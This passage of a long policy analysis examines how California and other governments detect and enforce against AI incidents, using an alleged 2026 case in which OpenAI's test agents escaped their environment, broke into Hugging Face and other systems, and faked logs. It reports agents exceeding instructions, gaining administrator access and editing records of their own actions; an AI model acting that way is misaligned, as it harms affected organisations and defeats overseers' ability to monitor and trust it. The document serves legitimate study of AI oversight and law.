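| EU code of practice | Voluntary | 5 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| AB 1 | A bill, introduced in December 2026 | 24 hours | 1 hour if lives are at imminent risk |

A report written within a day will leave a lot out. SB 53 already lets a developer file an amended report when it learns more, and a short deadline would make that provision much more important. A one-hour deadline also requires both the developer and the recipient to have somebody on duty.

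Members of the public can report incidents too, but under California law the emergency office "shall" review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public. If Hugging Face had reported the July attack as a victim, the office apparently could have left the report unread.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This could give the state an early look at models that nobody outside the company has used, but the summaries cannot reveal dangers that the company missed.

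The public will see little of this, because the reports are exempt from the public records law. Starting in 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary that combines the details and removes the names. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, identified only OpenAI and xAI as developers publicly known to have trained a model above the law's compute threshold. With so few companies covered, the summary may either contain little information or make it easy to guess which company each incident involved.

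Besides fuller reporting of serious incidents, Singer and colleagues stress triage, or deciding which reports need attention first. They count it among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. AB 1 would make triage harder because its wider definition and shorter deadline would bring the office more reports, each with less information.

### Demanding documents and testing models

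An official who can demand information does not have to wait for a developer to decide that an incident qualifies. SB 53 is supposed to let government bodies check companies' claims, but it sets out no procedure for inspecting a developer or testing its models, so officials mostly have to compare a company's documents with one another and with whatever they learn elsewhere. The company may redact parts of what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the full version for five years.

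California's attorney general instead relied on a subpoena, served on OpenAI on September 30, 71 days after the company disclosed that the agents were its own. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of stonewalling.

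That is one side's description, and companies often resist broad demands from an office that may soon sue them. Still, investigators seem to have obtained the number of incidents without the detail needed to judge how serious they were. When a company answers a subpoena slowly and with little detail, officials can either accept what they get or go to court for more. California sued less than seven weeks after serving its subpoena.

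European officials have more specific powers. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission set a deadline for a developer of general-purpose models to hand over the technical documents it must keep and any other information needed to check compliance. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may test a model itself if the documents are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such a test by sending the office a warning. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing and can ask for access to the model's source code. It can also fine a company that refuses access or gives misleading answers.

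These powers became enforceable on August 2, 2026. The AI Office does not appear to have announced any formal use of them by early December, though it could have asked for documents confidentially.

Even a willing regulator has to know what to ask for. Testing a model can show what it is able to do, but officials need logs to find out what copies of it did inside a company's network last July. They may not know that there is anything to look for in those logs.

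### Auditors, visiting and resident

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, to give what the California State Assembly's analysis called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The final law requires developers only to describe how they use outside assessors and to disclose how far they involved them in evaluating each new model, so a company that used none could apparently comply by saying so.

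California has since begun to address the shortage of auditors. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that laws signed in September 2026 set up a system of independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors. The governor's office calls these the country's first standards for outside audits of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* (de Boer) notes that the registry need not be fully working until January 1, 2029. The laws have not yet led to an audit of any model.

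Yearly audits also find incidents slowly. If incidents happen evenly through the year and each audit finds all those since the last audit, an incident goes undetected for six months on average. Audits are better at finding the weaknesses that let incidents go unnoticed, such as logs that nobody reads.

AB 1 would have the state permanently place evaluators inside developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, notes that the bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a commentator's close reading of the bill, reports that it would lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations and that the attorney general is formally co-sponsoring it. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill, assuming that legislators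 will fix some technical problems. When Mowshowitz wrote, the bill was a day old and no committee had amended it.

Evaluators could work inside AI companies, as American nuclear regulators' resident inspectors already do at power plants. They could hear about an escaped agent the same day, perhaps before senior managers do. They would have only a handful of companies to watch, whereas the four inspectors Parliament sent out in 1833 had several thousand mills.

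State assignment of auditors matters because an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to avoid upsetting the developer. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that on the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release. The evaluators may well catch problems that OpenAI's staff would miss, but the arrangement is voluntary, so OpenAI can presumably end it or decide what they see.

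Assigned evaluators would bring their own problems. They could come to share the outlook of the developer's staff they work alongside. They would also need access to unreleased models and the systems that guard them, so spies and thieves would have more people to target. The state would be hiring from a very small pool, and people with the right skills can usually earn far more at a developer than as state evaluators. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined California's emergency office, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

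### Whistleblowers

An employee can tell the state about an incident on the day it happens, whatever the company decides to do. SB 53 protects these employees from retaliation, but the strength of that protection depends on their job and what they report.

Any employee who reports a violation of the law to a government agency is protected. LawAI explains that this includes violations of SB 53, such as failing to report a critical safety incident, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or not following the company's published safety framework. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the violation happened.

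SB 53 protects fewer people when the danger they report breaks no law. It then covers only "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this definition could include most people whose work relates to safety or only a small specialist team, and that a court may have to decide which. The danger must also be "specific and substantial" and come from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 limits to mass casualties or enormous property damage. New York's general whistleblower law, by comparison, covers a serious danger to even one person.

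Suppose an OpenAI engineer had found the agents' message board in early July. Telling the attorney general that the agents were dangerous would have been risky, since the engineer might not have been a covered employee and could hardly have shown that dozens of lives were at risk. Reporting that the company was breaking its own safety framework would have been safer, if the engineer had good reason to think so. An engineer who is worried about rogue agents should not have to work out which report is safer before making one.

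SB 53 does not protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to look for weaknesses in models by attacking them. It does not protect outside evaluators either, so staff at the four firms OpenAI brought in could not rely on the law if they took their concerns to the state. The law also does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes critics' complaint that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards they had wanted. An analysis for the California Legislature dates the Assembly's last major amendments to September 5, 2025, less than four weeks before the governor signed the bill. "Illusion" is too strong for reports of lawbreaking, because every employee who makes one is protected. It is closer to the truth for reports of danger, since dangerous acts are often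 legal in a field with so few rules.

Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a firing or other punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A court can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, so the threat of an employee's lawsuit matters much more to a company with revenue above $500 million.

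Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send each whistleblower monthly updates and report the complaints to officers and directors every quarter. Developers may then fix problems faster than a government could, and directors will find it harder to say later that nobody told them, but the state does not learn of the complaints through this channel.

If an employee reports to the state, officials need the power to act. LawAI warns that the emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when no law has been broken. AB 1 would strengthen whistleblower protections and let the emergency office issue orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it.

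### Investigation after the event

Most of what outsiders know about the break-in comes from people who investigated it afterward. For example, METR's report revealed the faked logs about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

State officials moved at different speeds. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that a group of 15 attorneys general told OpenAI in early August to preserve everything related to the intrusion. Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice the attack for a week. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24, more than a month before California served its own.

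A demand to preserve records takes almost no effort to make and stops a company from deleting them, but it can't correct records that were false to begin with. If agents can edit the logs of their own behavior, investigators may end up relying on the agents' account of events. Developers could reduce this problem by copying logs to a system that the agents can't reach, and a law could require them to do so.

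Investigators also need accounts from more than one party. OpenAI said that the incident did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers, but someone who read only OpenAI's statement would have wrongly concluded that the intruders had accessed no customer data at all.

Investigating one well-known incident often uncovers others, which can shorten the time they go unnoticed. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that by September 30, OpenAI had paused training of its latest models to review cases in which agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI and outsiders have found several attacks similar to the one on Hugging Face, including one on a foreign government's health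 databases.

### Which source would save the most time

| Source | Delay it mainly shortens | Cost in secrecy | Cost in security | Cost in staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Discovery to official knowledge | The public sees little | Reports may describe unfixed flaws | Low per report |
| Document demands and tests | Official knowledge to enforcement | Trade secrets leave the company | Moderate, higher if testers get source code | High, for lawyers and engineers |
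| Yearly audits | Harm to discovery, indirectly | Auditors see confidential methods | Moderate | High once a year |
| Resident evaluators | Harm to official knowledge | Outsiders see trade secrets every day | High, since more people can reach unreleased models | Highest |
| Whistleblowers | Discovery to official knowledge, if the company is silent | Hard for the company to control | Low with a secure channel | Low until someone comes forward |
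| Later investigation | Official knowledge to enforcement | Evidence may stay sealed for years | Low | High |

Resident evaluators would probably save the most time on incidents that the developer has not noticed or does not want to report. They are the most expensive source of information, so it makes sense to reserve them for the few companies with the most capable models, as AB 1 would. Their value depends on a clear duty to tell the state what they find, since otherwise they could know about an incident before the public does without having to report it.

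Broader whistleblower protection offers the most benefit for its cost. Extending it to contractors and outside evaluators would cost the state very little, and it would help even if few people used it, because a company that expects a leak gains less by hiding an incident. But nobody can count on a whistleblower coming forward, and an employee with valuable stock and friends on the team has many reasons to stay quiet.

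None of this would have made much difference to the timing of California's case against OpenAI, because the break-in was public within weeks. The state lacked detailed evidence, so a duty to keep tamper-proof logs and hand them over within a fixed number of days would have helped more than a faster first report.

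## Bringing the first case and choosing the law to use

Once officials know that something has gone wrong, they need a law that covers it. California had a new statute on frontier AI when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit over the attack, filed on November 16, 2026, relied on an unfair competition law from 1933 and a public nuisance law from 1872.

### Which law goes with which commitment

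A company's public promise is not usually a contract, because nobody gave the company anything in return. But if the promise misleads the public, the company may have broken a law against deception. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue under the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general and many local prosecutors can sue, as can any person or organization that lost money or property because of the practice.

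Deception law is better at enforcing descriptions than plans. The claim "We test our models in a sealed environment" is false if the environment leaks. But a company that says "We will pause if our models become too dangerous" and later changes its mind has not necessarily deceived anyone, unless it never meant to keep the promise or went on advertising it after dropping it. So an AI company could probably abandon the White House accord without breaking a deception law, but it could not safely claim that outside auditors had checked its models if they hadn't.

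Securities law covers what a company tells investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors who lost money can both sue over a false statement that would matter to a buyer of shares. They usually have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. But a company can be liable for even an innocent error in the registration statement it files before selling shares to the public.

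Securities law gives companies a strong reason to describe their risks frankly. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), from a separate lawsuit against five AI developers, cites Anthropic's registration statement, in which the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident might cost more than the entire insurance industry could cover. An investor who read that would struggle to claim later that Anthropic hid the danger. But warning shareholders doesn't make a model safer, and a company can comply with securities law by admitting that its safeguards are weak.

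Normally, only the parties to a contract and anyone they meant to benefit can enforce it. Courts usually award money for the loss, and order a party to keep its promise only if money would be inadequate. These rules can make safety promises difficult to enforce, because the people who benefit most from such promises are usually not parties, and a party may find it hard to put a price on a risk that has not yet caused harm.

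A statute usually specifies who can enforce it. For example, only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. Some new AI laws don't specify an enforcer, including AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. LawAI expects any enforcement of AB 2013 to go through California's Unfair Competition Law.

| Commitment | Law | Who may sue | What a court can usually order |
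|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge or safety claim | Deception law | The FTC, state attorneys general, and sometimes local prosecutors or people who lost money | An end to the practice, repayment, and sometimes penalties |
| Statement to investors | Securities law | The SEC and investors | Damages and penalties |
| Contract or settlement | Contract law | The parties, and occasionally people they meant to benefit | Damages, and less often performance |
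| SB 53 | The statute itself | The attorney general | Penalties |

The FTC could in principle bring a deception case about AI safety claims. In July 2023, news outlets reported that it was investigating whether OpenAI had harmed consumers through false statements by ChatGPT or poor data security. More than three years later, that investigation does not appear to have led to a case.

### From the attack to the courthouse

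California took four months to go from a public incident to a lawsuit. This timeline counts from July 16, 2026, when Hugging Face announced the attack:

| Date | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that the agents were its own | 5 |
| By September 6 | Bonta opens an investigation | 52 at most |
| September 29 | A nonprofit sues OpenAI | 75 |
| September 30 | Bonta's office serves a subpoena | 76 |
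| November 16 | California sues | 123 |

The attack happened a little before the announcement, so slightly more than 123 days passed between the harm and the lawsuit. Bonta's office was involved before the formal investigation began. He said it had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

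The response lag is longer than 123 days because it ends only with effective enforcement. No court had ordered OpenAI to do anything by early December, so the lag had passed 140 days and was still growing.

### Unfair competition and public nuisance

California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state has to prove only one of these.

A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The state need not show that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that a particular customer believed it. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but that it broke its own internal policies and kept experimenting despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. OpenAI did not have to publish reassuring descriptions of its testing, but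 any it published had to be accurate, which is how a voluntary promise can end up in court.

"Unfair" is vaguer, and judges have used several tests for it, including one that weighs the harm a practice does against its usefulness. Here the state argues that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment they could escape from, and that the attack was therefore "entirely foreseeable". This argument does not depend on anything OpenAI told the public.

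A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Traditional examples are a blocked road and a polluted river. A court can order the person responsible to remove the danger, which lawyers call abatement. Local governments in California stretched the idea much further when they sued companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was poisonous. Santa Clara County started the case in 2000. A judge found the companies liable, and in 2019 they agreed to pay $305 million to settle.

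OpenAI could argue that an attack on one company's computers did not interfere with a public right. The state answers that every government, business and person with an internet connection must now pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments. The company might also argue that it has repaired its test environment, so there is no danger left to remove. The complaint already addresses this by describing later discoveries of similar attacks, including one in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

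OpenAI has made this second argument harder for itself. It wrote in an August statement, quoted in San Jose Inside's *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026), that without sufficient safeguards its models "can find and exploit security weaknesses across multiple computer systems". This warning supports the state's claim that the danger is continuing.

According to Xinhua, the state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, abate the nuisance, repay any money it obtained improperly, surrender any profits from the practices, and pay a penalty for each violation. The first two orders would matter most for safety because they could change how OpenAI tests its models, but they would also be the hardest to write. A judge would have to decide how isolated a test environment must be, and would probably have to rely on outside experts to check that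 OpenAI had complied.

Other prosecutors had already paired these claims. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June, before the break-in, under the state's law against deceptive practices and for public nuisance. That suit concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, and the Attorney General is seeking to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

### Why SB 53 is in the background

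The caption of California's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. Neither the caption nor the introduction cites SB 53. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) also describes only the unfair competition and nuisance claims.

The state could still use SB 53 in the case through the "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff treat a violation of almost any other law as unfair competition. If OpenAI violated SB 53, the state could cite the violation to request the orders it is already seeking.

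This could be useful because some of the allegations closely resemble conduct that SB 53 forbids. The complaint accuses OpenAI of ignoring its internal policies and misleading people about its safeguards. Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework or makes a materially misleading statement about how it is following the framework. Neither violation requires an injury, so the threshold that kept the break-in out of the reporting rules would not be an obstacle.

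A prosecutor might still prefer the older law. The policies that OpenAI allegedly ignored may not be part of its published framework, which covers catastrophic risks, not every lapse in a test environment. SB 53 also excuses a misleading statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. Its enforcement section provides for penalties but does not mention court orders, so a win under SB 53 alone might not let a judge change how OpenAI runs its tests.

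In early 2025, California Attorney General Bonta's office issued two legal advisories reminding businesses that existing state law applies to AI. MLex reported that the decades-old laws the office listed included the Unfair Competition Law, the state's antitrust law, and a privacy law from 1967.

General laws are also harder for Congress to override. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Bonta opposed the ban, and it failed that July. Later versions of the proposal made some allowance for laws that apply to every business. A state that relies only on AI-specific statutes could lose its case if Congress passes a stronger ban.

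### OpenAI's defense, and what the court has decided

OpenAI has publicly replied that it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem. As Smalley reports, the company points out that it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. It also objects to being singled out over a problem known to every major AI lab.

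Those steps may persuade a judge that OpenAI no longer needs supervision, but they do not answer the charge that its earlier statements were misleading. OpenAI's objection that it was unfairly singled out is reasonable, since other companies' models have also misbehaved on real websites and California has not sued those companies over it. But a business cannot usually defend itself by showing that its competitors do the same thing. If every lab knew about the problem, OpenAI would also find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

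The court has not decided whether any of the state's allegations are true. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's response was not due before mid-December. OpenAI can first ask the judge to dismiss the case. The judge would then assume that the state's allegations are true and decide only whether the alleged conduct would break the law. If OpenAI lost that motion, the state would still have to prove its case or settle.

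California could ask for a temporary order before trial, which would be the fastest way to get effective enforcement from the lawsuit. It does not appear to have done so by early December.

### The agreement California already had

California was already involved in OpenAI's safety arrangements. In October 2025, Bonta agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring in return for a binding agreement that included security commitments. One was to keep an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model. The committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model meets the company's usual risk limits.

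The state could enforce the agreement as a contract, which it could not do with a blog post. But Bonta sued for unfair competition and nuisance, and there are good reasons not to base the case on the agreement. The committee's clearest power is over the release of models, and the break-in happened during testing. To prove a breach, the state might have to show what the committee knew and whether it did its job, and outsiders know little about either. Even if it proved a breach, California would struggle to show that it had lost money itself, so it would need the judge to order OpenAI to do what it had agreed to do.

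The agreement may also have helped by giving Bonta's office a reason to know how OpenAI organizes its safety work before anything went wrong. The state sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation as well as the company, and California's attorney general has long had authority over charities.

Bonta has less leverage now than in 2025, when OpenAI needed his cooperation. The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, has urged him to revisit the deal before OpenAI sells shares to the public, and to examine whether the foundation is keeping its commitments and is independent enough. If the company disagrees with his conclusions, he may have to go to court to change anything. An official who expects to need new terms later should ask for them while the company still needs something from the official, or include a date for renegotiation.

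### The plaintiffs who were quicker

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit public interest law group, sued OpenAI on September 29 (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The state sued 48 days later.

LASST is suing under California's computer crime law, which forbids anyone to "knowingly and without permission" access another person's computer system. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST expects to rely on another California statute if OpenAI argues that the agents did the hacking. Since January 1, 2026, that statute has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

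The new statute removes one defense, but LASST must still prove its case. "Knowingly" will probably be the hardest element to prove, because OpenAI had told the agents to hack only inside the test and says it learned of the attack days later. LASST alleges that the company knew its agents were already out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If that is true, a court might find that OpenAI knew enough. Bonta's claims are safer here because neither requires proof that OpenAI knew about the intrusion while it was happening.

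LASST also has to show that it is entitled to sue. The computer crime law gives that right to the owner of the computers, and Hugging Face does not appear to have used it. An outside group would normally have to sue under the Unfair Competition Law and show that it lost money or property. In 2023, California's Supreme Court made this easier by ruling that an organization can count as a loss the staff time it spends responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission.

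On November 12, four nonprofits filed a much broader suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want a court to halt further development. Their complaint relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that AI has about a 25 percent chance of going "really, really badly".

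Executives' public warnings are decent evidence that their companies foresaw serious harm, but citing them in a lawsuit may make executives less willing to discuss the risks in public. The suit also asks a judge to decide whether anyone should be building these systems at all, a question legislatures have been avoiding. Judges are much more likely to order repairs to a test environment that has already leaked than to decide that question.

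Private plaintiffs were quicker partly because they prepared less. They could rely on public reports, while Bonta's office used a subpoena to obtain OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. Private groups cannot collect penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, but they can start a case when an attorney general is slow or unwilling to act.

### An accusation only the attorney general can pursue

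In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by failing to publish the risk tiers that its framework promises. OpenAI denied the accusation.

This kind of case should be comparatively easy to investigate. An official can compare what the framework promises with what OpenAI has published, without reconstructing what hundreds of agents did inside a private network. The case also doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. If the documents are missing and SB 53 requires them, the only serious dispute would be about what the framework means.

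That dispute can be enough to protect a company, because a company that writes its own rules can usually find an interpretation under which it complied. Earlier, in February, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

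The Midas Project cannot seek penalties itself. It can only try to persuade the attorney general to act, and he does not appear to have announced a case over either accusation. Bonta's office may be investigating in private, may have found nothing wrong, or may be too busy with the larger suit. Outsiders cannot tell which, or whether OpenAI is obeying the rule.

### An 1899 law against 1970 pollution

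The Refuse Act is an older example of prosecutors finding a new use for an old law. Congress passed it in 1899, mainly to keep rivers and harbors clear for ships. It banned dumping "any refuse matter of any kind or description whatever" into navigable waters without a permit, except for liquid from streets and sewers. For decades, officials used it mostly against waste that could obstruct boats.

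In the spring of 1970, the discovery of mercury in fish from the Great Lakes region alarmed the public. The main federal water pollution law relied on conferences and long negotiations, so it could not stop a factory quickly. The Refuse Act offered a faster route because its wording did not mention ships and the Supreme Court had already read it broadly. In July, the Justice Department sued ten companies for discharging mercury. By September, the Interior Department reported that mercury discharges from the plants it monitored had fallen by about 86 percent.

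The law had been available for 71 years, and some of the factories had been polluting for much of that time. But once the public knew about the mercury, officials needed only about four months to bring cases, much as California did with OpenAI. The discharges fell before any trial, so a lawsuit can change a company's behavior long before a judge rules. Public anger and pressure from the states probably helped.

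The Refuse Act worked less well as a permanent system. It banned nearly all industrial waste but set no limits that a factory could aim for. President Nixon created a permit program under it in December 1970, and a court blocked the program a year later. In 1973, the Supreme Court ruled that a chemical company could defend itself by showing that the government's old, narrow reading of the law had misled the company. By then Congress had passed the Clean Water Act of 1972, which required permits with specific limits.

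### A deadline that produced damages

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 had the precision that the Refuse Act lacked. Under the 1982 act, the Department of Energy signed contracts with the owners of nuclear power plants, who paid a fee on the electricity they sold. In return, the department promised to start taking away their used fuel by January 31, 1998.

The department missed the date because it had nowhere to put the fuel. It had argued since 1995 that it owed the companies nothing until a storage site was ready, but a federal appeals court rejected that argument in 1996. The next year, the court barred the department from excusing the delay as unavoidable, but refused to order it to take the fuel because the companies could seek money under their contracts.

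The companies did, and the government has paid them more than $10 billion. The country still has no permanent repository. Work on the planned site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada stopped around 2010 after years of opposition from the state. The damages put little pressure on the department because they come from a general government fund for legal judgments, not its own budget.

Clear wording and a party with the right to sue were therefore enough to establish a breach, but they did not produce the repository the law was meant to create. Courts were reluctant to order such a large project and could not remove the political opposition to it. An AI contract could fail in the same way if a developer promised a safeguard that nobody yet knew how to build, because a court could award damages but could not get the safeguard built.

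### Do old laws act sooner?

California's choice supports the view that general laws reach new dangers sooner than specific ones. Its suit came 123 days after Hugging Face's announcement, while SB 53 had been in force for more than ten months with no publicly known enforcement case. General laws have decades of precedent and prosecutors experienced in using them. They are also broad enough to cover AI agents without their drafters having foreseen them.

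The comparison is a little unfair to SB 53. After an incident, prosecutors can choose from dozens of old laws, and at least one is very likely to fit, while a new law is judged by whether it covers that particular incident. The Unfair Competition Law has also not yet made OpenAI do anything, so its only advantage so far is that it led to a court case sooner.

A case can also take years after it is filed. Hackers first broke into the computers of the hotel company Wyndham in 2008. In 2012 the FTC sued under its general law, arguing partly that Wyndham had misled customers about its security. The company challenged the agency's authority to regulate data security, lost on appeal in 2015 and settled that December. The settlement came more than seven years after the first break-in and more than three years after the FTC sued. The lawsuit took that long largely because nobody had established in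 advance whether the old law applied.

That uncertainty is the best argument for specific laws. Before July 2026, an OpenAI engineer could not have learned from the Unfair Competition Law how well to isolate a test environment. Bonta warned companies in his advisories that the law applied to them, but the advisories could not supply that detail. If OpenAI settles, other developers will learn what it agreed to, but they still won't know what the law requires of them.

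General laws are also usually enforced after someone has been harmed. A court can issue an order to prevent the next incident, as California is asking, but it first needs reason to expect one. Waiting for the first incident would be a very bad way to handle a risk like an engineered pandemic.

The Refuse Act suggests that an old law can be useful while legislators write a better one. It stopped some of the worst discharges in the meantime, and its weaknesses showed Congress what the new law needed. A new AI law can also make old ones easier to use. California's ban on the autonomy defense is about a sentence long, and a plaintiff used it within nine months of it taking effect. SB 53 also helps by requiring developers to publish specific safety claims, which a prosecutor can later compare with what they did.

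Legislators could amend SB 53 to state that a violation counts as unfair competition and that a court may order a developer to correct it. They could also let local prosecutors bring these cases. Under the current text, if the attorney general decides not to act on an accusation like the Midas Project's, nobody else can seek the law's penalties.

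## Setting penalties that outweigh the gain from a breach

A prosecutor can win a case without changing how anyone behaves if the company made more from the breach than it paid for it. Economists have a simple test for this, usually traced to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Let *G* be the company's gain from breaking the rule, *p* the probability of punishment, and *F* the penalty. Breaking the rule pays if

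*G* > *p* × *F*

Delay weakens the penalty, because the company can invest the money while it waits. If it earns a yearly return of *r* and pays after *t* years, breaking the rule pays if

*G* > *p* × *F* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

Suppose a developer would gain $500 million by releasing a model a month early, before finishing the safety tests it promised. It earns 10 percent a year on its money and faces a 50 percent chance of punishment, which is roughly the chance if detecting the breach, bringing a case and imposing a penalty each succeed 80 percent of the time.

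| Years until payment | Penalty needed to match the gain | Expected cost, in today's money, of a fixed $1 billion fine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $500 million |
| 2 | $1.21 billion | $413 million |
| 4 | $1.46 billion | $342 million |
| 7 | $1.95 billion | $257 million |

The Wyndham hotel case was settled about seven years after the first break-in. With that long a delay, a fine equal to the gain is worth only about half as much as one paid immediately. Legislators could fix this by charging interest from the day of the breach. A low chance of punishment is harder to fix. If the chance is 10 percent, the penalty for a breach that gains a company $500 million would have to be $5 billion, even if the company paid at once.

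The test doesn't count the customers, employees and reputation a company could lose through a breach, and some executives obey the law because it is the law. Penalties may therefore not need to be quite this large.

### What the laws allow

SB 53's penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The clause covers unreported incidents, missing documents and a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. In the example, one violation would cost the developer $500,000 on average, a thousandth of what it gained.

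New York's legislature originally chose maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended law cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois has the same lower limits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

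General consumer laws set much smaller penalties per violation, but prosecutors may be able to count far more violations. California's limit for unfair competition is $2,500 per violation, according to the California Attorney General's *Civil Fraud*. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation in its suit over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

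| Law | Maximum penalty | Violations needed to reach $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 1,000 |
| New York and Illinois AI laws | $1 million, then $3 million | 334 |
| Florida deceptive practices law | $10,000 per violation | 100,000 |
| California Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | 400,000 |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 1, if turnover is above about $33 billion |

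SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, and a billion-dollar fine for a late report would be disproportionate. But the same $1 million limit applies when a developer ignores its own framework and releases a dangerous model.

The EU's limit rises with a company's turnover. A developer with $40 billion in yearly turnover could owe $1.2 billion, which is enough in the example if the developer pays promptly. One with $5 billion could owe only $150 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* specifies turnover in the "preceding financial year", which in EU competition law means the year before the decision. If courts read the AI Act the same way, a fast-growing developer's maximum fine would rise while the case continued. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it would probably impose less than the maximum.

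### What counts as one violation?

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation but does not define what counts as one violation. If a developer ignores its framework for 30 days, a judge might count one violation or 30, so the maximum total penalty could be $1 million or $30 million.

The range is much wider in California's case against OpenAI. Xinhua reports that the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The maximum would be $400,000 if a judge counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control as a violation, and $3.5 million if the judge counted each of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. If the judge counted every reader of a misleading safety claim, and a million people had read it, the maximum would be $5 billion.

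California courts have rejected the most extreme ways of counting violations. In a 1979 case over a real estate agent's misleading newspaper advertisement, an appeals court refused to count the newspaper's whole circulation because the penalty could have exceeded $2.5 billion. It did allow prosecutors to count people who had read the advertisement or responded to it.

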